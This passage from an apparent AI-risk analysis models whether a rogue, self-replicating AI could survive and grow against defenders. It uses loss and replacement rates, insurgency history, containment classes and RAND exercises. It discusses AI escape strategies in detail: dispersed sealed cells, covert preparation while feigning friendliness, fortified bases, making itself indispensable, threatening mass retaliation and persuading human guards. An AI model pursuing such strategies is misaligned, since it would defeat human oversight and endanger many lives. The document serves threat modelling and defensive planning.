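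Separated copies may also stop cooperating. They would have different memories and problems, and a cell short of money might put its own survival ahead of a plan it hadn't heard about for six months. Nobody knows how quickly this would happen. The drift in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* was in the weights of models during training, which is different from a disagreement about aims, and an AI that never retrained its copies would avoid that drift in weights.

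Cells may be able to work together without a headquarters. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) presents an economic model of a company whose division managers have private information and their own interests. As coordination becomes more important, the managers communicate better with one another but worse with headquarters. Leaving decisions to them can therefore work better than central control, even when coordination matters a great deal. An AI's cells could perhaps do the same, but they would have to communicate with one another, which sealing is meant to prevent.

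### Efficiency against security

Criminals have long faced this choice. In *The Efficiency/Security Trade-Off in Criminal Networks* (2007), the criminologists Morselli, Giguère and Petit argued that a group's structure depends on how soon it has to act. Drug traffickers need regular deliveries to make money, so they communicate often, usually through a few central people. Terrorists preparing a single attack can wait much longer, which lets them keep their members apart.

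Separate cells would give more protection to an AI waiting to strike once, because it would be more like the terrorists. An AI with a three-year plan and monthly bills would be more like the traffickers.

*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) presents an economic model of the trade-off. Members of a criminal organisation can't take a dishonest colleague to court, so they need other reasons to trust each other. One reason is that someone who knows enough to harm a colleague can punish him for cheating. But the police can use the same information if they arrest the person who has it. The best arrangement may be a set of cells or a hierarchy, depending on the circumstances.

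In a companion paper, *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008), the network adapts to what the authorities can legally do to detainees and how much they can learn from them. Defenders may therefore benefit from getting better at reading captured computers even if they never capture another, because an AI that knows about the improvement may put less on each computer and work less efficiently.

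Copies of an AI might need less of this kind of trust than criminals do, because they begin with the same aims. Splitting into cells would then hamper the AI less than it hampers a gang. But defenders who captured a computer could immediately read anything the AI had left unencrypted on it, whereas a captured criminal can refuse to talk. The AI's human employees would still have the usual reasons to cheat, so it couldn't organise them as loosely as its copies.

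A Montreal drug network shows how much loss an organisation can absorb. *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network* (Morselli and Petit, 2007) follows the network through a two-year investigation in which police seized 11 shipments but arrested nobody until the final phase. The network kept operating; the shipments were replaceable, and the people who arranged them were still free.

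The same case shows why persistence is weak evidence of security. Morselli and Petit could reconstruct the network because the police had been intercepting its members' communications. The network looked resilient from outside because it kept going after 11 seizures, but investigators were collecting what they needed to end it. Defenders who found an AI might do the same if they could tolerate letting it keep working.

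### The 2024 argument about many cells

In 2024, people who study AI risk argued online about whether the world could shut down AIs that had escaped and were copying themselves. One participant thought this might be very hard even with a concerted effort, and even if the AIs were only about as capable as humans. The AIs could work as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with enough labour to organise security in its own way. Governments have spent huge sums on fighting insurgents and hacker groups and have seldom eliminated them.

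The claim's proponent didn't expect such AIs to get even 5% of the world's AI chips, or to be able to take over with these skills alone.

An opponent replied that the more work the AIs did, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. It might be hard to stop them from stealing money, but it would be easier to stop them from buying computing with it. They would also have far less computing than the leading companies, so they would fall behind unless those companies slowed down. If governments could agree on a slowdown, they could probably agree to restrict escaped AIs too. A third participant doubted the last point, because companies that employ people are easier to find and regulate than AIs that don't.

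The position assumes that each cell's security fails for different reasons from the others', so that β is close to zero. METR's findings on stealth and the shared message board in the Hugging Face incident don't support that assumption for the agents of early and mid-2026, though this evidence could soon be out of date. The historical comparison also leaves out how much insurgents give up by scattering, since many survive for decades without governing anything.

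Much of the disagreement disappears if we treat survival and power as separate questions. The proponent mainly defended the claim that some of the AIs would survive, while the objections about computing and detection mainly concerned how much the AIs could do.

### Which aims dispersal protects

Dispersal helps most with survival. A stored copy of the weights has no staff and needs no power until somebody runs it. If a search had an independent 90% chance of finding each of 20 copies, at least one would remain 88% of the time. A shared cause could reduce that figure, but few events would reach every disk in every country. Barnett and colleagues warn that controlling a model may become impossible once its weights have spread, so they put much of their effort into preventing the spread.

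Dispersal partly protects an AI's ability to operate at scale, and how much depends on the plan. Sealed cells could write software or run small frauds for years, since each job fits on one site and losing a cell means losing only that cell's work. Dispersal would hinder a plan to train a better model or build a factory more, because training needs fast links and a factory needs a large sum of money in one place. An analyst who knows the plan should ask what share of the AI's resources must work together at one time. If most of them must, the AI will have trouble carrying out the plan while dispersed.

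Dispersal gives the least protection to an AI that wants to rule. People can't obey orders unless they know whom to obey, or pay taxes unless they know where to send them, so much of a ruler's apparatus has to be visible. An AI government could still keep spare data centres and deputies in several regions, as human governments do, so that no single strike would remove it. But it would have to respond when one region rebelled, and cells that barely communicate couldn't send help.

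## Compare the rate of loss with the rate of replacement

An AI can lose sites every month and still grow, as long as it sets up new ones faster. In the earlier calculations, the AI could at most replace the sites it lost. But an AI with money and spare labour could also expand, so an analyst needs to compare how fast it loses sites with how fast it gains them.

### Growth and loss as two rates

Biologists describe animal populations with a birth-death model, in which each animal has some chance of breeding and some chance of dying in any month. For an AI, let g be the rate at which each site produces new ones, and λ the rate at which defenders remove them. Starting from N₀ sites, the average number after t months is:

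N(t) = N₀ × e^((g − λ)t)

Suppose g is 10% a month and λ is 6%. The AI then grows by about 4% a month and doubles in about 17 months. If it starts with 20 sites, it will have set up 50 new ones and lost 30 by then, so defenders could report 30 successful raids even though the AI had doubled in size.

If λ rises to 12%, the AI shrinks by about 2% a month and eventually disappears, but this may take longer than defenders expect. An AI that starts with 20 sites has a 50% chance of still having at least one after seven years. If λ is 20%, it has a 50% chance of lasting just over two years. It would probably become unable to carry out a large plan long before it lost its last site, since at 12% it would have about ten sites left after three years.

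Defenders can also reduce g. Cutting it from 10% to 5% would make the AI shrink even if λ stayed at 6%. The identity checks that Barnett and colleagues suggest might lower g by making new accounts harder to open.

A site in this model must be able to run and to set up other sites, so the part that takes longest to obtain limits g. The invented robot company could replace its rented servers in a day but needed six months to replace its workshop. If every new site needed a workshop, an analyst who measured growth by counting copies of the AI would greatly overestimate it.

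### The early window

The average hides the risk that an AI with one site will lose it before setting up another. Let q be the chance that this site and all the sites that descend from it eventually disappear. Either defenders remove the site before it produces another, with probability λ/(g + λ), or it produces another, with probability g/(g + λ). Once there are two sites, both lines have to die out, which has probability q². So:

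q = λ/(g + λ) + q² × g/(g + λ)

When the replacement rate g is larger than the loss rate λ, a line that starts from one site has a q = λ/g chance of dying out. An AI that starts with n separate sites dies out only if all n lines do, so its chance of dying out is (λ/g)ⁿ. When λ is at least as large as g, the AI is certain to die out eventually. The table assumes g is 10% a month.

| Monthly loss rate (λ) | Starting with one site | Starting with five | Starting with twenty |
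|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | 0.2% | Almost nil |
| 6% | 60% | 8% | Almost nil |
| 9% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 12% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A newly independent AI has so few separate holdings that a little bad luck could wipe it out, which helps to explain why Gruetzemacher considers the self-exfiltration window so urgent. Much of the danger comes early. With λ at 6%, an AI with one site has a 36% chance of dying out within a year. If it survives the year, it has about 2.5 sites on average, and its risk of ever dying out has fallen from 60% to 37%.

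The sites have to be separate for this to work, so five servers on one cloud account count as a single site. An AI might therefore remain in the early window for a long time, even while running thousands of copies of itself. METR found that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment but not make it robust, which fits an AI in this position.

At the other extreme, Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and consumer devices. Together they are hard to eradicate, and the model gives the same result. With λ at 9%, an AI with one site has a 90% chance of dying out, while a swarm with a hundred separate sites has about one chance in 38,000 of doing so.

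The early window can also reopen after a crackdown. Gruetzemacher warns that if defenders relax emergency measures before removing the AI completely, they may face roughly the same danger as before. If the measures leave one working site and λ then falls back to 6%, the AI has a 40% chance of growing back. If they leave five, the chance is 92%.

### When the model misleads

The model treats losses as independent, so it leaves out common-cause failures. Such a failure can turn growth into decline even if it removes only some of the sites. With g at 10% and λ at 6%, the AI grows by about 62% a year. If defenders also removed half its sites in one sweep each year, it would end each year with about 19% fewer sites than it began with.

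Both rates can change as the two sides learn. If defenders found a reliable way to recognise the AI's accounts, they could suddenly raise λ for every site. The AI could then lower λ by abandoning whatever had exposed its sites.

λ can also fall without anyone learning anything. Suppose defenders find half the sites at a rate of 10% a month because they are careless, and the other half at 2% because they are careful. The average is 6%. If the AI adds no sites, then after a year most of the careless ones have gone, and the average loss rate among the rest is about 4.2%. Defenders who saw their finds drying up might think that they had nearly finished, when they had mainly run out of easy targets.

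An AI also can't grow at 10% a month forever, because it will eventually run short of chips, money or willing people. Suppose g starts at 10% but falls steadily as the AI expands, reaching zero at some ceiling. With λ at 6%, the AI stops growing at 40% of that ceiling. If the ceiling is 50 sites, the AI hovers around 20 and lasts for centuries on average. If the ceiling is ten, it hovers around four, and a run of bad luck wipes it out after about 11 years on average. Restricting the supply of chips could therefore keep an AI permanently small enough to be wiped out by chance.

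### The Tamil Tigers' supply ships

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, fought from 1983 to 2009 for an independent homeland in northern and eastern Sri Lanka. They began with bank robberies and attacks on police stations and later governed territory. At their height they controlled a third of the country's coastline and raised several hundred million dollars a year, according to *Strategy and adaptation in counterinsurgency*, an article in the Australian Army's journal.

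Povlock (2011) argues in *A Guerilla War At Sea* that holding territory changed how the Tigers fought. Earlier, they had gone back to guerrilla attacks whenever conventional battles went badly. During a ceasefire that began in 2002, they got used to governing something like a state, and when full-scale war resumed in 2006, they tried to defend their land. Defending it took more ammunition than ambushes did, and the Tigers relied on shipments by sea to supply it.

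The Tigers kept their reserves on merchant ships that served as floating warehouses, far enough out that the navy couldn't reach them. With the help of Indian intelligence, the navy sank the first of these ships on 17 September 2006, about 120 nautical miles from Sri Lanka. The Tigers moved the others further away, and the navy followed. It sank one in February 2007 and two in March, almost 900 nautical miles out. That autumn it caught a convoy more than 1,400 nautical miles from Sri Lanka, sank three ships, and destroyed the last one three weeks later.

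That makes eight ships. *Sri Lanka Navy*, a page on the GlobalSecurity website, gives the same total and puts their cargo at more than 10,000 tons. A navy headline that Povlock cites mentions a tenth ship. On either count, the Tigers lost nearly all their floating reserves in about 13 months and replaced almost nothing. Distance had protected the ships until somebody told the navy where they were.

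The Tigers kept fighting after losing their ships because they still had ammunition hidden on land. But they could no longer replace what they fired, and they ran short of artillery shells and mortar rounds as the army advanced. They could force more people to fight, but they couldn't replace their experienced commanders. In May 2009, about a year and a half after the last ship sank, the army killed their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, and destroyed what was left of his forces.

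The navy also lost between a third and a half of its vessels between 1990 and 2002, but it bought more from Israel and China. It fought 21 battles with the Tigers' boats in 2006, 11 in 2007 and four in 2008. Povlock observes that no single battle was a catastrophe for either side, but that only the navy could sustain the losses.

The Tigers' defeat has several other explanations. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) credits much of the success at sea to the navy's new small, fast boats. Beehner (2010), in *What Sri Lanka Can Teach Us About COIN* (counterinsurgency), attributes the victory to brute military force. The army grew from 120,000 soldiers in 2006 to 200,000 in 2009, and China provided about $1 billion. A senior Tiger commander had defected with some of his fighters, and foreign governments had begun to block the group's fundraising.

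The sinkings probably hastened the defeat, but an army that grew by two-thirds in three years might have won without them. The navy's commander called them a major turning point in the war, but his position gave him an obvious reason to think so.

The case also supports the exposure argument less clearly than it seems. The Tigers lasted more than twenty years while they could fall back on guerrilla fighting, but under three years once they tried to hold their ground. Ford, writing at the US Air War College, notes that they had matured from an insurgency into a conventional force by the end. But their opponent became much stronger at the same time, so nobody can say how long they would have held the same territory against the army as it was in 2002.

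The victory also took many lives. Pinney (2014), in *Can the Sri Lanka Army be Described as a Counterinsurgency Force?*, reports that the government put deaths in the final phase at 9,000, while a United Nations report put them at 40,000.

### Islamic State without its territory

Islamic State outlived the loss of its territory, and it had already recovered once before that. In June 2010 the American commander in Iraq announced that his forces and their Iraqi allies had killed or captured 34 of the 42 top leaders of its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq. American troops left at the end of 2011, civil war spread in neighbouring Syria, and in June 2014 the group captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities. At its peak, it ruled nearly eight million people.

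By March 2019 the Islamic State had lost its last village in Syria. Its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, died in an American raid that October. Yet in August 2020 the United Nations estimated that more than 10,000 of its fighters were still active in Iraq and Syria, mostly in small cells. In January 2022 the group attacked a prison in north-eastern Syria to free its members.

Islamic State may have lost its territory simply because its opponents were so strong. An American-led coalition of more than 70 countries bombed it while Iraqi and Kurdish-led forces advanced on the ground, and Russia and Iran supported a separate campaign in Syria. The Iraqi army, fighting alone, had fled from Mosul in 2014. But the group had helped to create the alliance against it by declaring a state and attacking nearly everyone around it. Its cities, oil wells and tax offices also gave the alliance fixed targets.

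Its survival also has more than one explanation. The group had learned to operate without territory during its years underground. It also benefited from weak governments and an unfinished civil war, which would have kept λ low for almost any armed group in the area. Either way, it kept thousands of fighters but could no longer tax or govern millions of people.

In January 2021, police from eight countries seized control of the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malicious software. By November, Emotet was back, with another botnet installing it on computers.

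### Thirty insurgencies

It's easy to pick two or three cases that suit a theory. *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010), from the American research organisation RAND, summarises RAND's broader comparison of 30 insurgencies, not including Sri Lanka's. In that comparison, the insurgents' ability to replace people, weapons and money mattered even more than their popularity.

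Governments won eight of the 30 conflicts. They disrupted at least three of the insurgents' sources of supply in every win and no more than two in any loss. Popularity and supply favoured different sides in five conflicts, and the side with the advantage in supply won all five. In 14 of the 22 defeats, the government had gained a temporary advantage through repression. Insurgents could survive a high rate of loss if they could replace what they lost after the pressure eased.

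RAND could not tell which practice mattered most, because winning governments did so many things well at once. A government that is already winning can also cut off supplies more easily, so some of the link between cutting supplies and winning may result from victory rather than cause it.

The same figures count against a strong version of the exposure argument, since the insurgents came out ahead in 22 of the 30 conflicts. Some of them kept what they took, such as the Rwandan rebels who seized power in 1994 and were still governing three decades later. However, a separate RAND study of how insurgencies end found that governments tend to outlast insurgents, mainly because they are usually stronger and better organised, according to the news service Inside Defense. A group that takes power gains many of those strengths.

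### People, copies and physical supplies

The human cases are probably a poor guide to how fast an AI could replace its workers. A commander with twenty years of experience takes twenty years to replace, but an AI could copy everything it had learned to a new machine as fast as it could transfer the files. It might therefore recover in an afternoon from the kind of loss that crippled the Tigers. Its copies might also be less likely to desert, since they would have no families to go home to.

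The supply ships are a better guide, because an AI can't copy a chip, a building or a bank account. It would have to buy, steal or borrow these, and how quickly it could do so would depend partly on other people. Losses could also be much faster. The Sri Lankan army needed nearly three years to clear the Tigers' territory, whereas a cloud company could take only minutes to close every account it had identified.

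An analyst can't estimate g or λ for an AI from these few cases, but they do suggest which signs to watch. The separate RAND study found that rates of desertion, defection and infiltration can mark a turning point, as can civilians' willingness to report what they see. For an AI with human employees, the equivalent would be more of them resigning or going to the police.

An analyst could also estimate the rates directly by repeating the comparison of two independent searches every few months. Suppose the estimates are 20 sites in January and 26 in July, and defenders removed eight in between. The AI must have set up about 14 new ones. With an average of 23 sites over the six months, g is about 10% a month and λ is about 6%, so the AI is growing despite the raids.

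## Judge whether defenders can act on what they find

Defenders can raise an AI's rate of loss only if they can remove what they find. A cloud company can close a fraudulent account in minutes and hurt nobody else. But if an AI ran a country's power grid, everyone would know where it was, and switching it off might kill people.

### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into classes by how much critical infrastructure they interrupt. Against an AI that is deliberately resisting human control, he recommends matching the class to the severity of the incident, escalating in steps, and keeping each step in place until defenders have verified that the threat is gone.

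| Class | What defenders do | Harm to other people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor more closely, isolate particular systems, use AI against the AI, and at most disrupt one data centre | Little from the response, though the AI may already have done serious damage |
| 1 | Shut down groups of computers or whole cloud regions, divide or cut networks, disable robots | Large economic losses, and failing supply chains if the disruption lasts for days |
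| 2 | Shut down power and production | Loss of medical care, food and water, probably for billions of people |

The jump from Class 0 to Class 1 is likely to be large. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI too big to stop at one data centre has probably spread to many, so closing two or three will rarely be enough. Class 1 also works only if the AI still depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach.

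He suggests that defenders should use a class of measures when the damage from the AI is roughly as large as the damage the measures would do. A simple way to apply this is to act if:

p × e × L > C

Here p is the chance that the threat is real, e is the chance that the measure would stop it, L is the harm the AI would otherwise do, and C is the harm the measure does. If a network shutdown would cost $200 billion and is certain to stop the AI from doing $2 trillion of damage, defenders should act once they think the threat is more than 10% likely to be real. If the shutdown has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold rises to 20%.

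The formula is a poor guide to Class 2. If the AI might permanently end human control, L is so large that even a tiny p would justify cutting off the world's electricity. Gruetzemacher avoids this by reserving Class 2 for the imminent loss of human control, and by requiring both extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level. But he acknowledges that defenders may be unlikely to reach such confidence quickly.

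### Removing the AI before lifting the measures

Containment can leave an AI confined but intact. Gruetzemacher calls the next step threat neutralisation. Defenders who lift containment before neutralising the threat will face roughly the same danger as before, or a worse one because the AI will have learned from its failed attempt.

Dormant copies could start running again when the machines and networks came back. An AI still running in confinement could also try to deceive or persuade the people trying to remove it. Gruetzemacher says that leaving some of the measures in place indefinitely, or replacing the computers and networks altogether, would be a nearly certain remedy. He doubts that governments would do this unless the damage had been close to existential. The AI would probably stay quiet, and the temptation to restore services would be strong.

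Even careful defenders might restore them too soon. Suppose a shutdown costs $70 billion a week, the AI's return would cost $1 trillion, and there is a 40% chance that a working copy remains. Suppose also that each extra week of searching halves that chance. The first extra week reduces the expected loss by $200 billion and the second by $100 billion, but the third reduces it by only $50 billion, which is less than the $70 billion that week of shutdown costs. Defenders who followed this calculation would lift the shutdown after two extra weeks, with a 10% chance that the AI would return.

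### Three options with global reach

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against an AI that threatens a catastrophe and has spread around the world or is about to.

The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Nuclear warheads exploding in space would induce high voltages in wires on the ground. Where the pulse was strongest, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up about 500 volts, which could destroy small electronic parts. But a metal-clad building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may also have good shielding.

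One nuclear warhead would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and fire back. The pulse might also disable the power grid without destroying the AI, leaving people without the electricity and communications they needed to fight it.

The second option is a global internet shutdown, which Vermeer thinks defenders could attempt in three ways:

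- **Routing.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of them are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes through smaller networks.
- **Names.** Thirteen root servers help computers turn website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This may be easier than attacking routing, but many computers keep copies of the records that last for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
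- **Cables and exchanges.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, however, and satellites and private links would still work.

Any of these might slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but none would remove a copy. Defenders would then have to hunt for the copies without using the internet.

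The third option is to use specialised AI tools. Digital vermin, as Vermeer calls them, would copy themselves onto computers and take up processing power that the AI would otherwise use. A hunter/killer AI would look for the AI's copies and delete them. It might have whole data centres to run on while its target had to find computing wherever it could. But if defenders made it independent enough to win, they might lose control of it as well. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than a pulse or a shutdown, but they are still highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly after containment, because they can't immediately cut off the computing or electricity that an AI needs.

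Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. His pessimism applies less well to an AI that still depends on a few suppliers, because he assumes the AI can survive without human maintainers and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He thinks such measures would probably be better than a pulse when defenders know where the targets are.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

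*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants took the defenders' position. They played senior members of the National Security Council and had two hours to agree on advice for the president. RAND ran the exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants in total, 17 were current or former US officials and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

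The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

The participants wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If an AI was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so the participants wanted to know who was responsible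 before choosing a response.

This confusion could give an AI more time, or even lead its opponents to fight one another. A similar delay occurred outside the game when OpenAI needed an internal investigation to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The participants did identify some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down only those.

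Once participants learned that an AI was responsible, many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively. This is weak evidence about real AIs, because it was a premise of the scenario that the agents had spread everywhere. The participants' earlier difficulty identifying who was responsible is more informative, since it arose before anyone told them about the AI.

The work on containment also comes from a small group of researchers. Vermeer helped write the report on the exercise, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be.

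### Striking before the holdings come under attack

An AI might avoid a long defence by winning quickly. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide, summarises the stages of takeover that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in his book *Superintelligence*. The AI becomes able to improve itself, then prepares covertly by making a long-term plan and pretending to be friendly, and only afterwards acts openly.

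According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would get no second chance at controlling superintelligence. Engineers who lose a spacecraft can pay for another attempt, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a failure to control superintelligence could kill everyone.

A quick seizure of power may also require few resources. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

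The best reply is that an AI preparing covertly must keep its computers, money and helpers until the day it strikes. The longer it prepares, the more time defenders have to find them. The next table uses the earlier case of four indispensable holdings, each with a 5% monthly risk of loss. It also uses an invented figure for the chance that the strike works if the AI gets that far.

| Months of preparation | Chance that the strike works | Overall chance with one copy of each holding | Overall chance with two copies, replaced monthly |
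|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 20% | 11% | 19% |
| 6 | 40% | 12% | 38% |
| 12 | 80% | 7% | 71% |

If the AI has only one copy of each holding, it does best to strike after about six months, when its plan is still more likely to fail than to work. A second copy of each lets it wait. The reply is therefore strong only if defenders are searching and the AI's copies share some weakness.

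The AI also has to keep its power and servers running after the strike. Coup plotters take over a country that already has engineers and tax collectors, but an AI that killed or scattered the engineers would need robots that could repair power lines and replace failed servers. Power stations might run for a while without people, but they would eventually need repairs. So this escape works only if the AI can hold on to everything it needs for the strike until then, and has robots or obedient people ready to take over the next day.

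History gives some reason to doubt that a purely digital strike would be decisive. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He attributes this to three of their characteristics and expects AI to change all three, though not equally.

None of this would help people if the AI attacked anyway. An AI that misjudged its ability to run the power stations, or that expected its developer to replace it soon, might attack with little chance of keeping what it took. It would fail to hold power, but it could still kill a great many people.

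### A base that people cannot attack

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) accepts much of the exposure argument. He writes that if it became obvious that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of their servers were. The AIs would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories and build weapons.

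Human allies might own the headquarters on paper, making it hard for the authorities to recognise. The AIs might also deceive a company into thinking its servers were doing ordinary work, or make a deal with a government. Karnofsky thinks a fairly modest amount of property could be enough. Once the headquarters was strong enough, people would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

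A base like this could make an AI's holdings much easier to defend, since everything behind one wall counts as a single target. But chips, spare parts and probably electricity still have to come in from suppliers outside the wall.

Defenders who couldn't storm the base might be able to besiege it. The AI could avoid a siege only by bringing its power station, mines and factories inside, which would make the base much larger and harder to mistake for an ordinary business.

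The size of the AI population also matters. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. At the earlier price of $75 a day for a highly active agent, even 100 million copies would cost $7.5 billion a day. In his main scenario, people pay for most of this because the AIs are profitable. But then people also own the computers and can turn them off, unless the AIs keep deceiving their owners. A base that the AIs paid for themselves would probably be far smaller, at least until computing became much cheaper.

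The AI must also hold the site from the start of construction until it is strong enough to withstand an attack. If that took three years, and the AI had a 2% chance of losing the site each month, it would fail about half the time. Defenders therefore have the best chance of acting while the base is unfinished and still looks like an ordinary building, but that is also when they have the least reason to suspect it. Karnofsky expects that the nature of the threat could easily remain ambiguous even after people knew that the AIs wanted autonomy and were accumulating resources.

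### Becoming indispensable

An AI that kept hospitals running would not need to hide or fortify its servers. Karnofsky expects companies to use AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, and some of those AIs might eventually control robots and weapons. Gruetzemacher describes a gradual version, which he calls slow capture. Over several years, people come to rely on AI in critical sectors, lose the skills to manage without it, and stop supervising it properly.

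People's dependence on the AI protects it by raising C, the harm that defenders do by acting. In the earlier example, a shutdown cost $200 billion, and defenders should have acted once the chance of a real threat reached 10%. If people depended on the AI so heavily that a shutdown cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 50%. If the shutdown also had only a 50% chance of working, defenders should act only if they were certain the threat was real.

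The best reply is that people need the work done and usually don't care which system does it. A hospital that relies on one AI to schedule operations could switch to another AI or go back to human schedulers. An analyst can measure this by comparing how long replacing the AI would take with how long people could manage without it. If a replacement takes 30 days and the hospital can use paper records for three, the 27-day gap protects the AI. Defenders can shrink the gap by preparing a replacement or by practising with paper records.

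To keep that protection, the AI would have to remain useful for years and prevent anyone from building an alternative. It would also have to behave well for most of that time, because misbehavior would make people look harder for a replacement. And it would need to be indispensable in many places, or defenders could move the work elsewhere one service at a time.

The reply is much weaker if every replacement is a copy of the same AI or would cooperate with it. It also fails if people notice the danger only after they have lost the skills needed to replace the AI. But organisations have ordinary reasons to keep alternatives ready. A July 2026 RAND paper argues that AI misbehaviour, from minor mistakes to physical damage, will become a normal risk for businesses and governments.

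### Threatening retaliation

An AI could also leave its holdings visible if nobody dared to act against them. An episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast with researcher Carl Shulman includes the argument that an AI with biological weapons capable of killing most people would be on a par with the superpowers in mutually assured destruction. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on an online forum, describes a scenario in which an AI kills 1% of the world's population to frighten the rest into submission.

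Retaliation requires the AI to protect much less than an ordinary defence would, because one surviving weapon may be enough. As with the ten sites in the earlier example, a single sweep would be very unlikely to remove all of ten separate weapons stores. Once the weapons exist, retaliation is therefore the hardest of the four escapes for defenders to counter.

Before then, the AI has to make the weapons and a way to use them without being discovered. It also has to tell people about the threat, because a secret weapon deters nobody. Telling them would settle whether an AI was responsible, which the participants in RAND's exercise needed to know. It would also give many governments that might otherwise have ignored the AI a reason to work together.

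An extreme threat is also hard to believe when the loss is small. If defenders froze one bank account, the AI probably wouldn't kill most of the people who kept its power stations running while it still needed them. Defenders could then take its holdings one at a time, never giving it enough reason to carry out the threat. The AI could answer with smaller threats, such as a blackout for every account it lost, but those would be easier to endure and prepare for.

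Deterrence has to last as long as the AI wants to keep its holdings. If there were a 2% chance each year that someone called its bluff or made a mistake, there would be about a 45% chance of deterrence failing within 30 years. The AI might accept that risk, since nuclear powers live with a similar one, but people would face it too, and a failure might kill most of them.

Threats can also work in the defenders' favour. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* discusses kill switches as "democratic leverage" over an escaped AI. An AI that knew people could cut off its electricity might prefer to bargain, but only while it still needed that electricity.

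### Defenders have many points to protect too

Defenders have to protect their own assets while they attack an AI's. Hospitals, water supplies, power stations and the people who run them are at least as easy to find as anything the AI owns, and usually easier. The defenders' advantage in choosing where to strike doesn't help them protect these targets, because the AI can also choose where to strike.

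Defenders can't use the same effort for both protection and attack. If they had the same total budget as the AI in the Lotto game but used half of it to protect themselves, the AI's chance of keeping four indispensable holdings would rise from 12.5% to 25%. If they used three-quarters of it, the chance would be 50%. An AI that attacked them would have to divide its budget too, so it wouldn't get the full benefit.

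*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* responds to a RAND paper on safeguards against superintelligence. One of the RAND paper's ideas is to require several people to agree before anyone can bypass a control. If an AI could persuade any one person 30% of the time, it would persuade all three of three independent people only 2.7% of the time. But if 100 facilities each relied on three people, the AI would get into at least one facility 94% of the time. With six people at each, the chance would fall to 7%.

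Those figures assume that each person decides independently, but a lie that convinces one guard may convince the others. The commentary questions whether people could add enough human checks to everything an AI might use as a weapon. It also notes that intruders have already defeated some of the technical safeguards in the RAND paper. Stuxnet, for example, got into computers with no connection to the internet.

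Defenders can sometimes survive individual failures, however. A country can lose one power station and still have electricity, and it can get through a bad week without surrendering. An AI that wants to rule has to overcome many places like this and keep them under control. But if it wants only to release a lethal disease, one success may be enough, so defenders have to prevent every attempt. An AI could therefore be very dangerous even if it would be badly exposed when trying to rule.

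### What preparation changes

The online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* includes an argument that defenders should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". Protecting potential targets works even if nobody knows who is attacking. Hunting every possible attacker would require universal surveillance, which could be very dangerous if a powerful AI took control of it.

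Gruetzemacher proposes some protections that would be hard to defeat with software alone. Robots could have a check built into their hardware so that they need regular permission from computers under human control. Power stations could have a physical shutdown switch, and restarting them could require two people on site. Large-scale accidents, in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow, need automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading during a crash. Governments could install these breakers now with little political difficulty, and design them to disconnect the AI systems if the breakers fail.

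He also wants countries to prepare for the harm that containment would do, particularly to food, medicine and power supplies. Leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know that people can get through it. An AI may then be less confident that it can take control, because its opponents' threat to cut off infrastructure is more believable.

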